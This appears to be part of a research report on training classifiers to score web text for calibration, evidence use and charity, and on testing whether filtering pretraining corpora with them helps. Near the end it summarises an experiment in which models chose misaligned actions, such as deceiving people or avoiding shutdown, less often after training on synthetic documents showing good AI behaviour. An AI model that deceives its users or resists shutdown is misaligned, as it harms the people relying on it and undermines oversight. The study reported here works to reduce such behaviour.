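Annotators' beliefs can also influence ratings of ordinary web text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 online posts were, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to rate them as more racist (r = 0.53). Racist beliefs thus accounted for roughly a third of the variation between annotators in these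 ratings.

The researchers chose these posts carefully, so the effect may be smaller on typical material. In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators of varied race and politics for each post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower toxicity ratings. In both studies, more conservative annotators also gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English.

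Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with scores from PerspectiveAPI, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores agreed more closely with ratings from annotators who held more racist beliefs. A developer could therefore have made the same detector look better or worse by choosing different annotators.

Toxicity is different from reasoning quality, and a scale of racist beliefs is unusually close to the subject of the posts. Still, an annotator's view of cycle lanes could similarly be related to how they rate arguments about Dana's.

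### Three routes to a shared bias

Voters and experts can come to share a bias by agreeing with the same conclusions. If forum members and annotators all support cycle lanes, both groups will be slower to notice a gap in Dana's case. In *Change My View*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia use a mathematical model and 3,051 ChangeMyView debates to argue that persuasion depends on writer and reader coming to share the background assumptions they use to weigh evidence. If so, a delta may partly record that two people think alike, and an expert who thinks as they do will also find the argument convincing.

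Recruitment can also bring the community's biases into expert ratings. Annotators who understand a forum's subjects are easiest to find among its members, their colleagues and their students. These people may recognize an author even when the name is removed, or give credit for an unstated premise because everyone in their circle accepts it. The person who designs the rating process may belong to the same circle. If she writes the rating guide and picks examples that she and her friends admire, even outside annotators will learn to reward the forum's style.

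Voters and experts may also both like surface signs of care, such as hedges, links, length and technical terms. Universities teach this taste to people on all sides, so it can cross political and social lines. There is less direct evidence for this shared taste than for belief-driven judgments. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work finding that professional fact-checkers evaluate web information better than historians with PhDs do. The likely reason is that fact-checkers more often leave the page to see what other sources say. A historian who stays on the page has to judge it by its appearance, as the classifier does.

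These routes to shared bias need different remedies. Hiring annotators who oppose cycle lanes will offset a bias toward cycling, but it won't offset a bias toward footnotes if those annotators like footnotes too.

### Tests with edited pages

The most direct test is to change a feature of a page that shouldn't matter and see whether the scores change. The designer randomly assigns each annotator one version, since anyone who saw both would guess the purpose, and runs both versions through the classifier. If the edit moves the experts' and the classifier's scores in the same direction, they share the bias. If it moves only the classifier's scores, the experts don't have the bias, so the gold set can reveal it.

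A researcher can first test for bias about the author and source by showing half the annotators a page with its byline and website name, and the other half the same page without them. The Publication Plan's *Is abstract peer review affected by institutional and geographical bias?* (2021) describes a similar experiment on whether an author's institution and country affected how people judged scientific abstracts. Hiding names won't remove a bias about conclusions, which Mahoney found among reviewers who didn't know who the author was.

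She tests for that bias by reversing the conclusion and keeping the reasoning. One version of a page might say, "The council counted 9,100 shoppers a week before the lane and 8,900 after, so the lane is hurting trade." The other would swap the two figures and say that the lane is helping. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment by Deans-Browne and Singmann that used pairs of this kind. For each political topic, a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument contained essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left- and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. In the first of their three experiments, agreeing with an argument affected its rating about three times as much as its quality did. The participants were members of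 the public, so the ratio can't be applied to trained annotators.

The designer has to compare supporters and opponents separately. Suppose they give the two versions these average evidence scores, on the scale from 0 to 6:

| Annotators | "The lane helps trade" | "The lane hurts trade" |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters of the lane | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Opponents of the lane | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Equal numbers of both | 3.25 | 3.15 |

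Supporters favor their own side by 0.8 points and opponents by 0.6, but the bottom row shows almost no difference. The designer therefore needs to know each annotator's view. In their second experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked for participants' views either before or after the ratings, and the order had no apparent effect on the ratings.

Reversed pages work best on questions that annotators can't answer from general knowledge. If annotators already know that one conclusion is false, they have good reason to look harder at the argument for it. If they will also score faithfulness, the designer needs a matching set of invented sources.

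To test whether annotators respond to surface signs, the designer can add hedges to a bad argument. An edited version of the earlier blog passage might open, "I could be wrong, but the new cycle lane seems to be killing the high street," and keep the misreported study and the poor summary of the supporters' view. The scores for expressed certainty and for fit of confidence to evidence should change, because the author now sounds less sure, but the scores for relevance, faithfulness and charity should not. If faithfulness rises from 0 to 1, annotators are giving credit for a modest tone. The designer should write down which items ought to change before collecting any ratings. She can make similar edits that add irrelevant links, replace plain words with jargon, or pad the text to twice its length.

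These tests need about 140 independent ratings of each version, or 47 pages with three annotators per version, to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The classifier can score thousands of edited pages at almost no cost, so the designer can use it first to find the edits most worth showing to people.

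### Opposed panels and real outcomes

Edited pages can reveal only the biases that the designer thinks to test. Recruiting annotators who disagree with one another can guard against others. If half of a panel is biased toward a conclusion and the other half is equally biased against it, the biases cancel in the average rating, leaving reasoning quality and noise. The biases will rarely be exactly equal in practice, but the gap between the two halves' average ratings shows how large they are.

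Wojcik and colleagues cite a study in which ratings of headlines by small, politically balanced groups of crowd workers predicted whether most fact-checkers would call the headline true. Experts on opposite sides of a dispute can also agree about the state of the evidence. In a 1986 statement that The Skeptic's Dictionary quotes, the skeptic Ray Hyman and the parapsychologist Charles Honorton agreed that selective reporting couldn't reasonably explain the overall effect in a set of ESP experiments. They still disagreed about how far the effect was evidence for ESP, but agreed that stricter experiments by a wider range of researchers should settle the question. A panel rating arguments for charity could likewise include people from both sides, who wouldn't have to agree on the answer.

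Real outcomes are a more independent check, because whether a forecast comes true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of its author's style. The designer can have annotators rate the explanations behind resolved forecasts without telling them the results. Suppose accuracy reflects the same virtue V, plus luck and knowledge with a combined variance of 3. The classifier's scores and the experts' ratings from the opening example would then each correlate with accuracy at 1/√8, or about 0.35, whether or not they shared a bias. If one panel's ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.75 and another's at 0.50, but both panels predicted accuracy equally well, the first panel's extra agreement would probably come from shared bias.

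Most web pages contain no checkable forecasts, and earlier studies of forecasters' writing found only modest links between text and accuracy. Comparing annotators' ratings with forecasters' accuracy would require hundreds of forecasts and would reveal little about charity toward opposing views. It could still show whether annotators reward hedging more than accuracy justifies.

### The Community Notes model

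In Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, members write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other members rate whether each note is helpful. The system uses a statistical method to separate a note's quality from its raters' viewpoints. An earlier rule required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful" before the system would recommend it. A large group with one viewpoint could meet that threshold without support from the other side.

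Wojcik and colleagues describe the model that replaced it. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ,

where μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for votes that come from agreement. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the model learns the viewpoints from the pattern of votes alone, and nobody has to tell it who is on the left or right.

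The software chooses values that predict the known ratings well, with a penalty for large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) replicated the system with a penalty of 0.15 for leniency and helpfulness and 0.03 for viewpoint. Because the penalty for viewpoint is lower, the model tends to attribute a vote to viewpoint where it can. In the replication, a note counted as helpful if its helpfulness value, iₙ, was at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

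In this example of how the model works, six annotators support cycle lanes (f = 1) and two oppose them (f = −1). Each annotator answers yes or no to whether each of two pages uses evidence well. For simplicity, μ is 0.5, all annotators are equally lenient, and there are no penalties.

| | Supporters saying yes | Opponents saying yes | Overall | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |
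| Page B | 4 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 75% | 0.33 | −0.17 |

Both pages have the same share of yes votes. The model attributes page A's votes entirely to viewpoint and credits page B for appealing to both sides. Adding more supporters who voted the same way would raise page A's share but leave its iₙ at 0.

A designer could apply the model to her gold set by treating pages as notes and annotators as raters. Each page's iₙ would be its evidence or charity score, and each annotator's iᵤ would account for differences such as Hugo's tendency to score one point higher than Gita. Because she assigns the pages, she would also avoid a problem that Wojcik and colleagues report on X, where members tend to choose to rate notes from the opposing political side.

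The main obstacle is too little data. X's model had about 160,000 ratings from 7,544 people when Wojcik and colleagues developed it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that even with that much data, X used a single scale for viewpoint because a more complex model might have fitted noise in the early data. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that the official version still uses a single scale. A gold set of 500 pages with three annotators each has only 1,500 ratings, and the model would have to estimate 1,000 numbers for the pages alone, two for each page. A smaller study in which the same 20 annotators rated all of 100 pages would have 2,000 ratings and about 240 numbers to estimate. The designer could also use annotators' answers to a questionnaire instead of estimating their viewpoints.

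The model can't detect a bias that all the annotators share. If everyone has the same viewpoint f, the product f × fₙ is the same for every annotator who rates a page, so the model can't separate it from iₙ. A panel that unanimously likes footnotes would produce high iₙ scores for pages with footnotes. The model can also score a well-supported page too low. If one side rejects the page because it dislikes the conclusion, iₙ falls, even though the other side was right about the evidence. This is a greater risk for evidence use than for charity, where opponents' reactions are part of what the designer wants to measure.

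### When a shared standard is expertise

Forum members and experts may both value links because links let readers check a claim. If so, their agreement reflects knowledge of what good evidence looks like, and removing the influence of this shared preference would make the gold set worse. Treating every shared preference as bias could leave the expert panel with no standards.

The reply also applies to some of the experiments. Kaplan notes that relying on earlier evidence is reasonable if it is well founded. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that ESP is real and a 20% chance that any given study has a hidden flaw. A flawed study reports a positive result half the time. A sound one does so 80% of the time if ESP is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. After a positive result, the reader should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw from 20% to about 68%. Psychologists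 who doubted a study that supported astrology may have been reasoning this way.

But this argument justifies suspicion only about what a text leaves out, not a lower score for methods it describes in full. The guide asks annotators to rate what they can see and check. The impossible groups of three were in every version of Mahoney's manuscript, so they were equally wrong whatever the results. His reviewers also had less reason to be certain than the psychologists who judged astrology, because researchers in their field were still arguing about the effects of rewards.

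Experts can be both more skilled and more biased than novices. In a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) compared how psychological scientists and undergraduates judged invented studies. Beliefs about the hypothesis influenced both groups, especially the scientists, but only graduate students and faculty noticed when experimental results were weak. Replacing these experts with undergraduates might have reduced the bias, but the undergraduates would have missed real faults.

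The designer can compare what expertise and bias predict about a standard, such as a preference for links:

| Test | Expertise predicts | Bias predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Check outcomes | Claims that meet the standard turn out true more often | They are no more accurate |
| Ask qualified outsiders | They apply the standard too | Mostly insiders apply it |
| Imitate the feature, as with an irrelevant link | Raters give it no credit | Raters still give it credit |
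| Vary quality and conclusion separately | Scores follow quality | Scores follow the conclusion |

The results will often be mixed. For example, annotators might correctly ignore an irrelevant link on a page they disagree with but give it credit on one they like. Asking outsiders is the weakest of the four tests, because they may have learned the same habits at university or may not know enough to see why a standard matters. Imitation is probably the most useful test for evidence use, because it separates the feature from the reason for valuing it and doesn't require waiting for outcomes.

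### Whose authority a gold set carries

Even if a panel has no detectable bias, its ratings need a reason to count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the annotators whose judgments developers use to train chatbots. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designer's standards to cases the designer has no time to judge. Under the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Under the authority model, they represent a wider population and have some right to decide.

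The right panel depends on the annotators' role. If they extend the designer's judgment, she can overrule them when they depart from her intentions, but the gold set then measures only whether the classifier agrees with her. If they provide evidence about a fact, she should choose people with relevant knowledge and take their disagreement with her seriously. If they have authority, they should be a random or representative sample, and high agreement among them wouldn't indicate success, because a representative group may have real disagreements.

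Coyne recommends dividing an annotation task into separate dimensions and choosing the right model for each. In the rating guide, faithfulness is a question of fact, so it suits fact-checkers. Whether opponents would accept a summary of their view is a question about what a community believes, so the designer should ask a range of those opponents rather than rely on a philosopher's guess about their answer.

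Checking sources can't settle how to weight the parts of an overall score, such as how much an unfair summary should count against a page with excellent evidence. The designer can choose the weights herself and say so, or she can ask a representative group of the people who will use the model. Twelve philosophers would be well qualified to judge whether an argument is sound, but they have no special right to set the weights for everyone else.

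## Which results would justify filtering a corpus

Even if a virtue classifier matches the experts fairly well and edited pages reveal no serious shared bias, the developer doesn't know whether filtering with it will improve a model. Two teams have tested whether filters that agree better with quality judgments also select better training text, and they reached opposite conclusions. Both studied general text quality rather than the virtues, but the same question applies to filtering for virtue.

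### Two teams with opposite results

For *DataComp-LM*, 16 graduate students and professors of AI volunteered to judge 499 random web pages, with three volunteers per page marking it good or bad according to how useful it would be for training a language model. The instructions included a noodle recipe as a good example and dial-in details for a prayer line as a bad one. The team treated the majority vote as correct and measured how well its quality filters ranked good pages above bad ones. It also trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the text each filter selected.

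AskLLM, a filter that asks a language model whether a page would be helpful for training, agreed with the annotators best, with an AUROC of about 0.82. But the model trained on its selection scored about 28.5 on the 22 benchmark tasks, while several fastText filters with an AUROC of about 0.73 led to scores above 31. The best and worst fastText filters agreed with the annotators about equally well, so the human labels couldn't have helped the team choose between them. AskLLM did help a little, since its model scored 28.6 in the paper's main comparison and a model trained on web text that had passed only basic filters scored 27.5.

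Reflection's results, in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, support the opposite conclusion. The company prompted a language model to label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, then trained two classifiers on the labels, one with fastText and one of its own design. It compared them with two public classifiers on three sets of pages. The first was a natural sample labeled by a language model. The second contained about 100 other pages, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs. The third contained hand-picked pages with clear labels, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, chosen to test for particular weaknesses.

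| Test | *DataComp-LM* classifier | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection, fastText | Reflection, own design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample (AUROC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Hand-picked pages (AUROC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

Reflection also trained models of several sizes on English web text, using each classifier to decide which pages to repeat and how often. It reports that the classifiers ranked in the same order. With the classifier from *DataComp-LM*, a model would have needed about 35% more computation to predict general web text as well as it did with Reflection's best classifier. Which public classifier is better varies across the three sets of pages, so the claim about order is best supported for Reflection's own two classifiers.

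### Testing the explanations

The annotators for *DataComp-LM* agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so their kappa was at most 0.42. Noise like this could hide a real link between a filter's agreement with human labels and its value for training, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If it were, the link should appear on the 281 pages where all three annotators gave the same answer. Filters that agreed better with the labels on those pages did slightly better on one question-answering benchmark and worse on another, and most benchmarks showed no pattern. However, unanimous pages are also the easiest to judge.

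Language models may be better than people at recognizing useful training text, but that can't be enough by itself, because AskLLM relies on a language model's judgment and still did badly. Reflection's comparison also favors its own classifiers. On the natural sample, they had to predict the answers of the same judge that had labeled their training data. The hand-picked pages are a more independent test, and Reflection's best classifier did well on them too, but the company chose those pages itself.

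The two teams also compared different ranges of agreement. The sharpest contrast in *DataComp-LM* is between filters with agreement of 0.73 and one with 0.82, while Reflection's classifiers ranged from 0.60 to 0.95 on the natural sample. Very poor agreement may well predict a poor filter, even if small differences among moderately good filters predict little.

The teams also measured different outcomes. *DataComp-LM* measured accuracy on benchmarks, while Reflection measured how well models predicted web text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the same filter could improve one kind of result and worsen the other, so both teams could be right about the outcome they measured.

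Lack of variety is another plausible cause. *DataComp-LM* suggests that people may choose text that is too uniform. Its filters kept roughly the top 15% of pages, so a filter that favored a narrow range of text could remove whole kinds of writing. Reflection took its labeled pages from many topics and formats, with extra weight on rare formats. A developer could test this by applying AskLLM separately within each topic, so that every topic kept its share of the corpus. If the resulting model did much better, lack of variety was probably the cause.

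Because of the conflict, a developer still has to test a virtue filter with a training run, even if the filter agrees with experts, and has to choose carefully which outcome to measure.

### Why benchmark accuracy is the wrong outcome

Most benchmarks count correct answers. Two models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly get the same score, even if one assigns 70% confidence to every answer and the other assigns 95%. Their Brier scores would be 0.21 and about 0.27, because the second model is badly overconfident. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore miss the effect that a filter for calibration should have.

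Benchmark scores can also fall when a virtue filter works. The filter might improve the model's use of evidence but lower its score on a quiz about everyday physics, because it removed many practical pages. Benchmarks are still useful for measuring which abilities the filter weakens, but not for judging whether it achieved its purpose.

### An ablation with the right controls

The basic comparison is between a model trained on filtered text and one trained on the original corpus. But filtering also leaves less text, changes the mix of topics, and usually changes the average page length. The developer needs a separate control for each change that might explain the result.

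One control removes the same amount of text at random. A topic-matched control removes as much text from each topic as the virtue filter does, but chooses the pages within each topic at random. The developer can match format and length in the same way. Matching topics matters because quality filters often select by subject. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational value favors education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. A model trained on more history and fewer hotel advertisements might sound more careful regardless of the quality of reasoning in the history pages.

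In this invented example, the outcome is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better:

| Training text | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Original corpus | 12.0 |
| Random removal | 12.4 |
| Topic-matched removal | 10.1 |
| Virtue filter | 9.3 |

The virtue filter seems to improve calibration by 2.7 points over the original corpus, but by only 0.8 points over topic-matched removal. If models that differ only in their random starting point vary by about a point, the 0.8-point gain could be due to chance. A fifth model, trained on text selected by length and number of links, would show whether the virtue classifier is worth using instead of a much simpler one.

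Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used similar controls on a smaller scale in *Alignment Forecasting*. They filtered a set of 1,000 chatbot conversations to remove examples that might teach bad behavior, such as flattering the user. Then they fine-tuned four existing models, or trained them further, on the remaining conversations. They compared their filter with no filtering, a simpler classifier, and randomly removing half of the data.

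On multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues' filter led to the smallest increase in bad behavior in all four models, though it tied with the simpler classifier in one. Randomly removing half the data was the worst of the four methods in three models, so removing data doesn't help by itself. But the results were mixed when they compared the filter with random removal of the same amount of data. A developer who compared the filter only with random halving would have been too confident in it.

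Small differences in accuracy also need repeated training runs to confirm them. AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, trained Arabic models on equal amounts of text from four stages of cleaning. Average accuracy was 33.61% with raw text, 34.00% after some of the filters, 33.65% after all of them, and 34.03% after removing duplicates as well. All four results fall within half a point. The dip after full filtering may have occurred because the later filters removed useful text, or it may be chance.

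Repeated training runs are practical with small models. *DataComp-LM* estimates that training a model with 1.4 billion parameters takes about 240 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI training. Three runs on each of five versions of the corpus would take about 3,600 hours, slightly less than the 3,700 hours for a single run with 6.9 billion parameters. In that study, benchmark results at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.956 across ten methods of selecting data. Effects on reasoning might be less consistent between sizes, since a small model may be unable to write an argument worth rating.

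A small run can also hide the harm of discarding text. A large model may need to train on the remaining pages several times, while a small one finishes training before it runs out of new pages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a remedy. Reflection's final model trained on its English web text about 1.5 times on average, so the company reduced the text available to smaller models until they repeated it at the same rate. A test run of 80 billion tokens would therefore use about 53 billion tokens of unique text.

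### Measuring the virtues in a trained model

A page reveals only how confident its author sounds, but a developer can ask a model thousands of questions and check the answers. This makes calibration the easiest of the three virtues to measure in a model. The model gives a probability with each answer, and a program sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence. The average gap is

gap = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

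where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose a model is 90% confident on 600 questions and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident on another 400 and gets 65% right. The gap is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The developer should also report the Brier score, since a model can achieve a small gap by giving the same cautious probability every time. Questions about events after the end of the training data are best, because the model can't have memorized the answers.

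To test how well the model uses evidence, the developer can give it a question and several short sources, including one that is irrelevant and one that contradicts a claim in the question. Annotators then score the answer's relevance and faithfulness with the same rating guide they used for web pages. Checking faithfulness is much quicker than it was for web pages because the annotators already have all the sources.

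To test charity, the developer can have the model argue for one side of a dispute and summarize the other. People who hold the summarized view then rate whether the summary is accurate and addresses their main argument. The developer should repeat the task with the sides reversed, because a model that leans toward one side could otherwise seem charitable just because it was asked to summarize that side.

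In all three tests, annotators shouldn't know which corpus the model was trained on, and the virtue classifier shouldn't grade the answers. Training a model on text that the classifier scores highly will probably raise the scores of the model's answers, and this could happen even if the classifier rewards only hedging.

Multiple-choice versions are cheaper and suit small models, which can choose the fairer of two summaries even if they can't write one. But the results may not carry over to conversation, so improvement on multiple-choice questions alone is only preliminary evidence for a virtue filter. When Chen and colleagues had an automated auditor talk to one of their fine-tuned models, their filter still had the best average result. Bad behavior increased by 0.09 with the filter and 0.13 without filtering, but the uncertainty was large enough that the difference could easily be chance.

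### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Tice and colleagues tested whether descriptions of AI systems in pretraining data affect how a model behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the ordinary corpus and another on a version filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI (about 9% of the pretraining documents). They trained two others on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the text. One set of synthetic documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other described them behaving well in difficult situations.

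The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown. They had written synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503 separate.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, separate scenarios |
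|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more, even though the added documents made up a much smaller share of the text than the filter removed. Combining the two worked about as well as adding the good examples alone. The result also held for the separate scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorized answers from the synthetic documents.

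The researchers then put all the models through the same post-training, which included conversations about safety. The difference between the models shrank but didn't disappear. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. Bad examples had no similar lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained with them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

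That is encouraging evidence that pretraining can shape lasting habits. But the safety conversations mostly dealt with misuse and offensive content rather than the risks in the scenarios, so they did little to counter the effects of pretraining directly. Companies also use much more intensive post-training than this experiment did. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random starting points, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a 36-point difference.

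The experiment's results are weaker evidence about a virtue filter than they appear. A virtue filter removes poor reasoning on every subject, whereas the experiment's blocklist removed a single subject. The experiment's good documents also described explicitly how AI systems behave, which a carefully reasoned page about damp cellars does not do. A model trained on many such pages could learn to write like a surveyor about masonry without becoming more careful as an assistant.

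According to the researchers, filtering had a weak effect because a model that had read almost nothing about bad actions could not learn why another action was better. Their good documents often described an AI system that considered a bad action and rejected it. Similarly, a model might learn more about evidence from a page that corrects a misreported study than from a corpus with no misreported studies. A developer could directly compare discarding low-scoring documents, repeating high-scoring ones, and adding documents in which someone notices and fixes a fault in an argument.

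Such a comparison might not need a full pretraining run. Tice and colleagues measured a final rate of misaligned choices of 15.2% when they added good examples only during the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and 13.2% when they added them throughout. A developer could therefore start from an existing model and try several versions of the corpus at the end of its training. This would test the effect of adding or repeating text better than the effect of discarding it, since the existing model was already trained on the pages that the filter would remove.

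### From the forum to the wider web

A classifier trained on votes may rank web pages badly even if it ranks forum posts well. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the classifier from *DataComp-LM*, which learned partly from popular answers on ExplainLikeImFive, had a rank correlation of 0.017 with a language model's ranking of about 100 pages. With so few pages, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, but it is clearly low. Reflection's own fastText classifier reached 0.687, so this simple type of classifier can do much better with other training data.

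Reflection's classifier learned from ordinary web pages instead of forum answers, and its labels came from a language model instead of votes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using forum posts. A designer could separate the two differences by having annotators label a set of forum posts and a set of web pages, training one classifier on each, and testing both on the same gold set.

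If the forum is the problem, the votes can still help choose pages to label. Reflection used scores from an older, weaker classifier to choose which pages its language model should label, and made sure the sample covered many topics and formats. A designer could similarly use her vote-trained classifier to pick a few thousand web pages across its whole range of scores, have annotators rate them, and train a new classifier on the ratings. She would need a separate gold set to test the new classifier.

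Agreement should also be reported separately for each type of page, because a good average can hide poor agreement on some types. Reflection found that standard rules for removing low-quality web text would have deleted 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science text that it kept from the web. A page of equations has few ordinary sentences, so rules designed for prose can misclassify it as low-quality. A virtue classifier might similarly misclassify a terse safety notice as an unsupported claim.

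Applying the same cutoff to every source can change the mix of sources in a corpus, even if the classifier is accurate. Idahl and colleagues trained language models to label documents for 18 properties, including writing quality, depth of reasoning and commercial bias. In German text, their model rated 21.4% of documents in a collection of PDFs as excellent in quality, compared with 2.4% in a large collection of web pages. Keeping only the excellent documents would therefore shift the corpus toward PDFs. The developer may want that shift, but should choose it deliberately.

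They also found documents with heavy commercial bias in the top tier of another company's quality ranking, so a document can score well overall and still have a particular fault. However, their figures depend on a language model's labels. They checked its agreement with another language model instead of with people, and warn that the two could share errors. They had not yet tested whether filtering by these properties improves training.

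### Whose writing disappears

A filter will remove more writing from some groups of people than from others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied a version of GPT-3's quality filter to articles from US high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Its scores also didn't correspond well to other standards, such as factual accuracy or literary acclaim.

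A virtue classifier trained on a forum could have the same fault. The forum's members may mostly be graduates who use explicit percentages and standard academic English. Someone who learned English as an adult, or who writes in a regional dialect, can support a claim just as well. A plumber who has seen hundreds of damp cellars might give sound advice that scores low because it contains no links.

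To test whether a filter is biased against a group, researchers should compare how many pages it would remove from each group, using only pages that experts rated as good. Counting all the pages each group loses isn't enough, because groups may write about different subjects for different purposes. Suppose there are 1,000 well-supported pages in standard English and 1,000 in a regional dialect. If the filter keeps 800 of the first and 550 of the second, the dialect's share of these pages falls from 50% to 41%, although the pages were equally good.

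The experts might share the prejudice and rate the dialect pages too low. The designer can check this by having a fluent speaker rewrite pages in the other variety without changing the argument, then running the same kind of matched test as for hedges and conclusions. She should also include speakers of the dialect among the annotators. The developer usually can't tell who wrote a web page, so will rarely be able to measure every group's losses. A rough substitute is to look at which types of website lose the most well-rated pages.

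### Matching the evidence to the use

A classifier that isn't good enough for one use may be good enough for another. The following table, which is this report's own synthesis and not a published standard, lists uses from least to most risky. Each use requires the evidence in its own row and in every row above it.

| Use of the classifier | Evidence needed | Main cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
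| No use | None. This is the right choice if experts can't agree on the virtue, or if length and topic predict their ratings as well as the classifier does | The corpus misses a possible improvement |
| Sorting pages for human review | On a gold set of web pages, the classifier finds good or bad pages more efficiently than random sampling or a word counter | Reviewers waste time and overlook some pages |
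| Repeating high scorers | Agreement holds across types of page, edited pages reveal no large shared bias, and the trained model shows more of the virtue than one trained on a topic-matched control. The gain survives post-training at an acceptable cost in other abilities | Some styles and subjects get too much weight |
| Discarding low scorers | Experts have read many of the pages to be discarded and found few good ones. Groups lose similar shares of their good pages, pages to which the virtue doesn't apply are exempt, and discarding beats repeating in an ablation close to the final scale | Good writing disappears from the corpus and nobody notices |

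The requirements are lowest when the classifier is used for human review, because a person can correct its mistakes. Even the 14% precision in the earlier base-rate example could save reviewers time. They would still need to read some low-scoring pages to find what the classifier misses.

Repeating high-scoring pages changes the balance of the corpus less than discarding low-scoring ones. If a developer includes the top tenth of pages twice and keeps the length of training the same, every other page's weight falls by about 9%, whereas discarding a page reduces its weight to zero. In the dialect example, repeating the high-scoring pages would reduce the dialect's share of good pages from 50% to 46%, while discarding would reduce it to 41%. The bias remains, but the model can still learn from every page.

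A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. A page may score low because its argument is bad, because it differs from the forum, or because it contains no argument, as with a bus timetable. The last group may be very large on the web, and a filter that discarded it would mostly remove text that experts had never judged to be bad.

Showing that few good pages were discarded requires many ratings. If annotators read 300 random discards and find no good ones, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are good. If 850,000 pages were discarded, 1% would still be 8,500 good pages. If most of those came from the same group of writers or dealt with the same subject, the model could lose much of what it would have learned from those writers or about that subject.

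Strict filtering can still improve benchmark scores. In *DataComp-LM*, keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But the best cutoff can change with the size of the training run. Reflection kept nine of its twenty tiers for the final model because the best number had grown with scale, from three in its smallest tests to six in its largest. Copying the cutoff from a small test would have discarded text that the larger model could use.

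A developer who has good evidence for repeating high-scoring pages but not for discarding low-scoring ones could keep a random share of the low scorers, such as one page in four. Annotators could then read a sample of the pages left out. If they often find well-supported pages in that sample, the developer can keep a larger share in the next training run.
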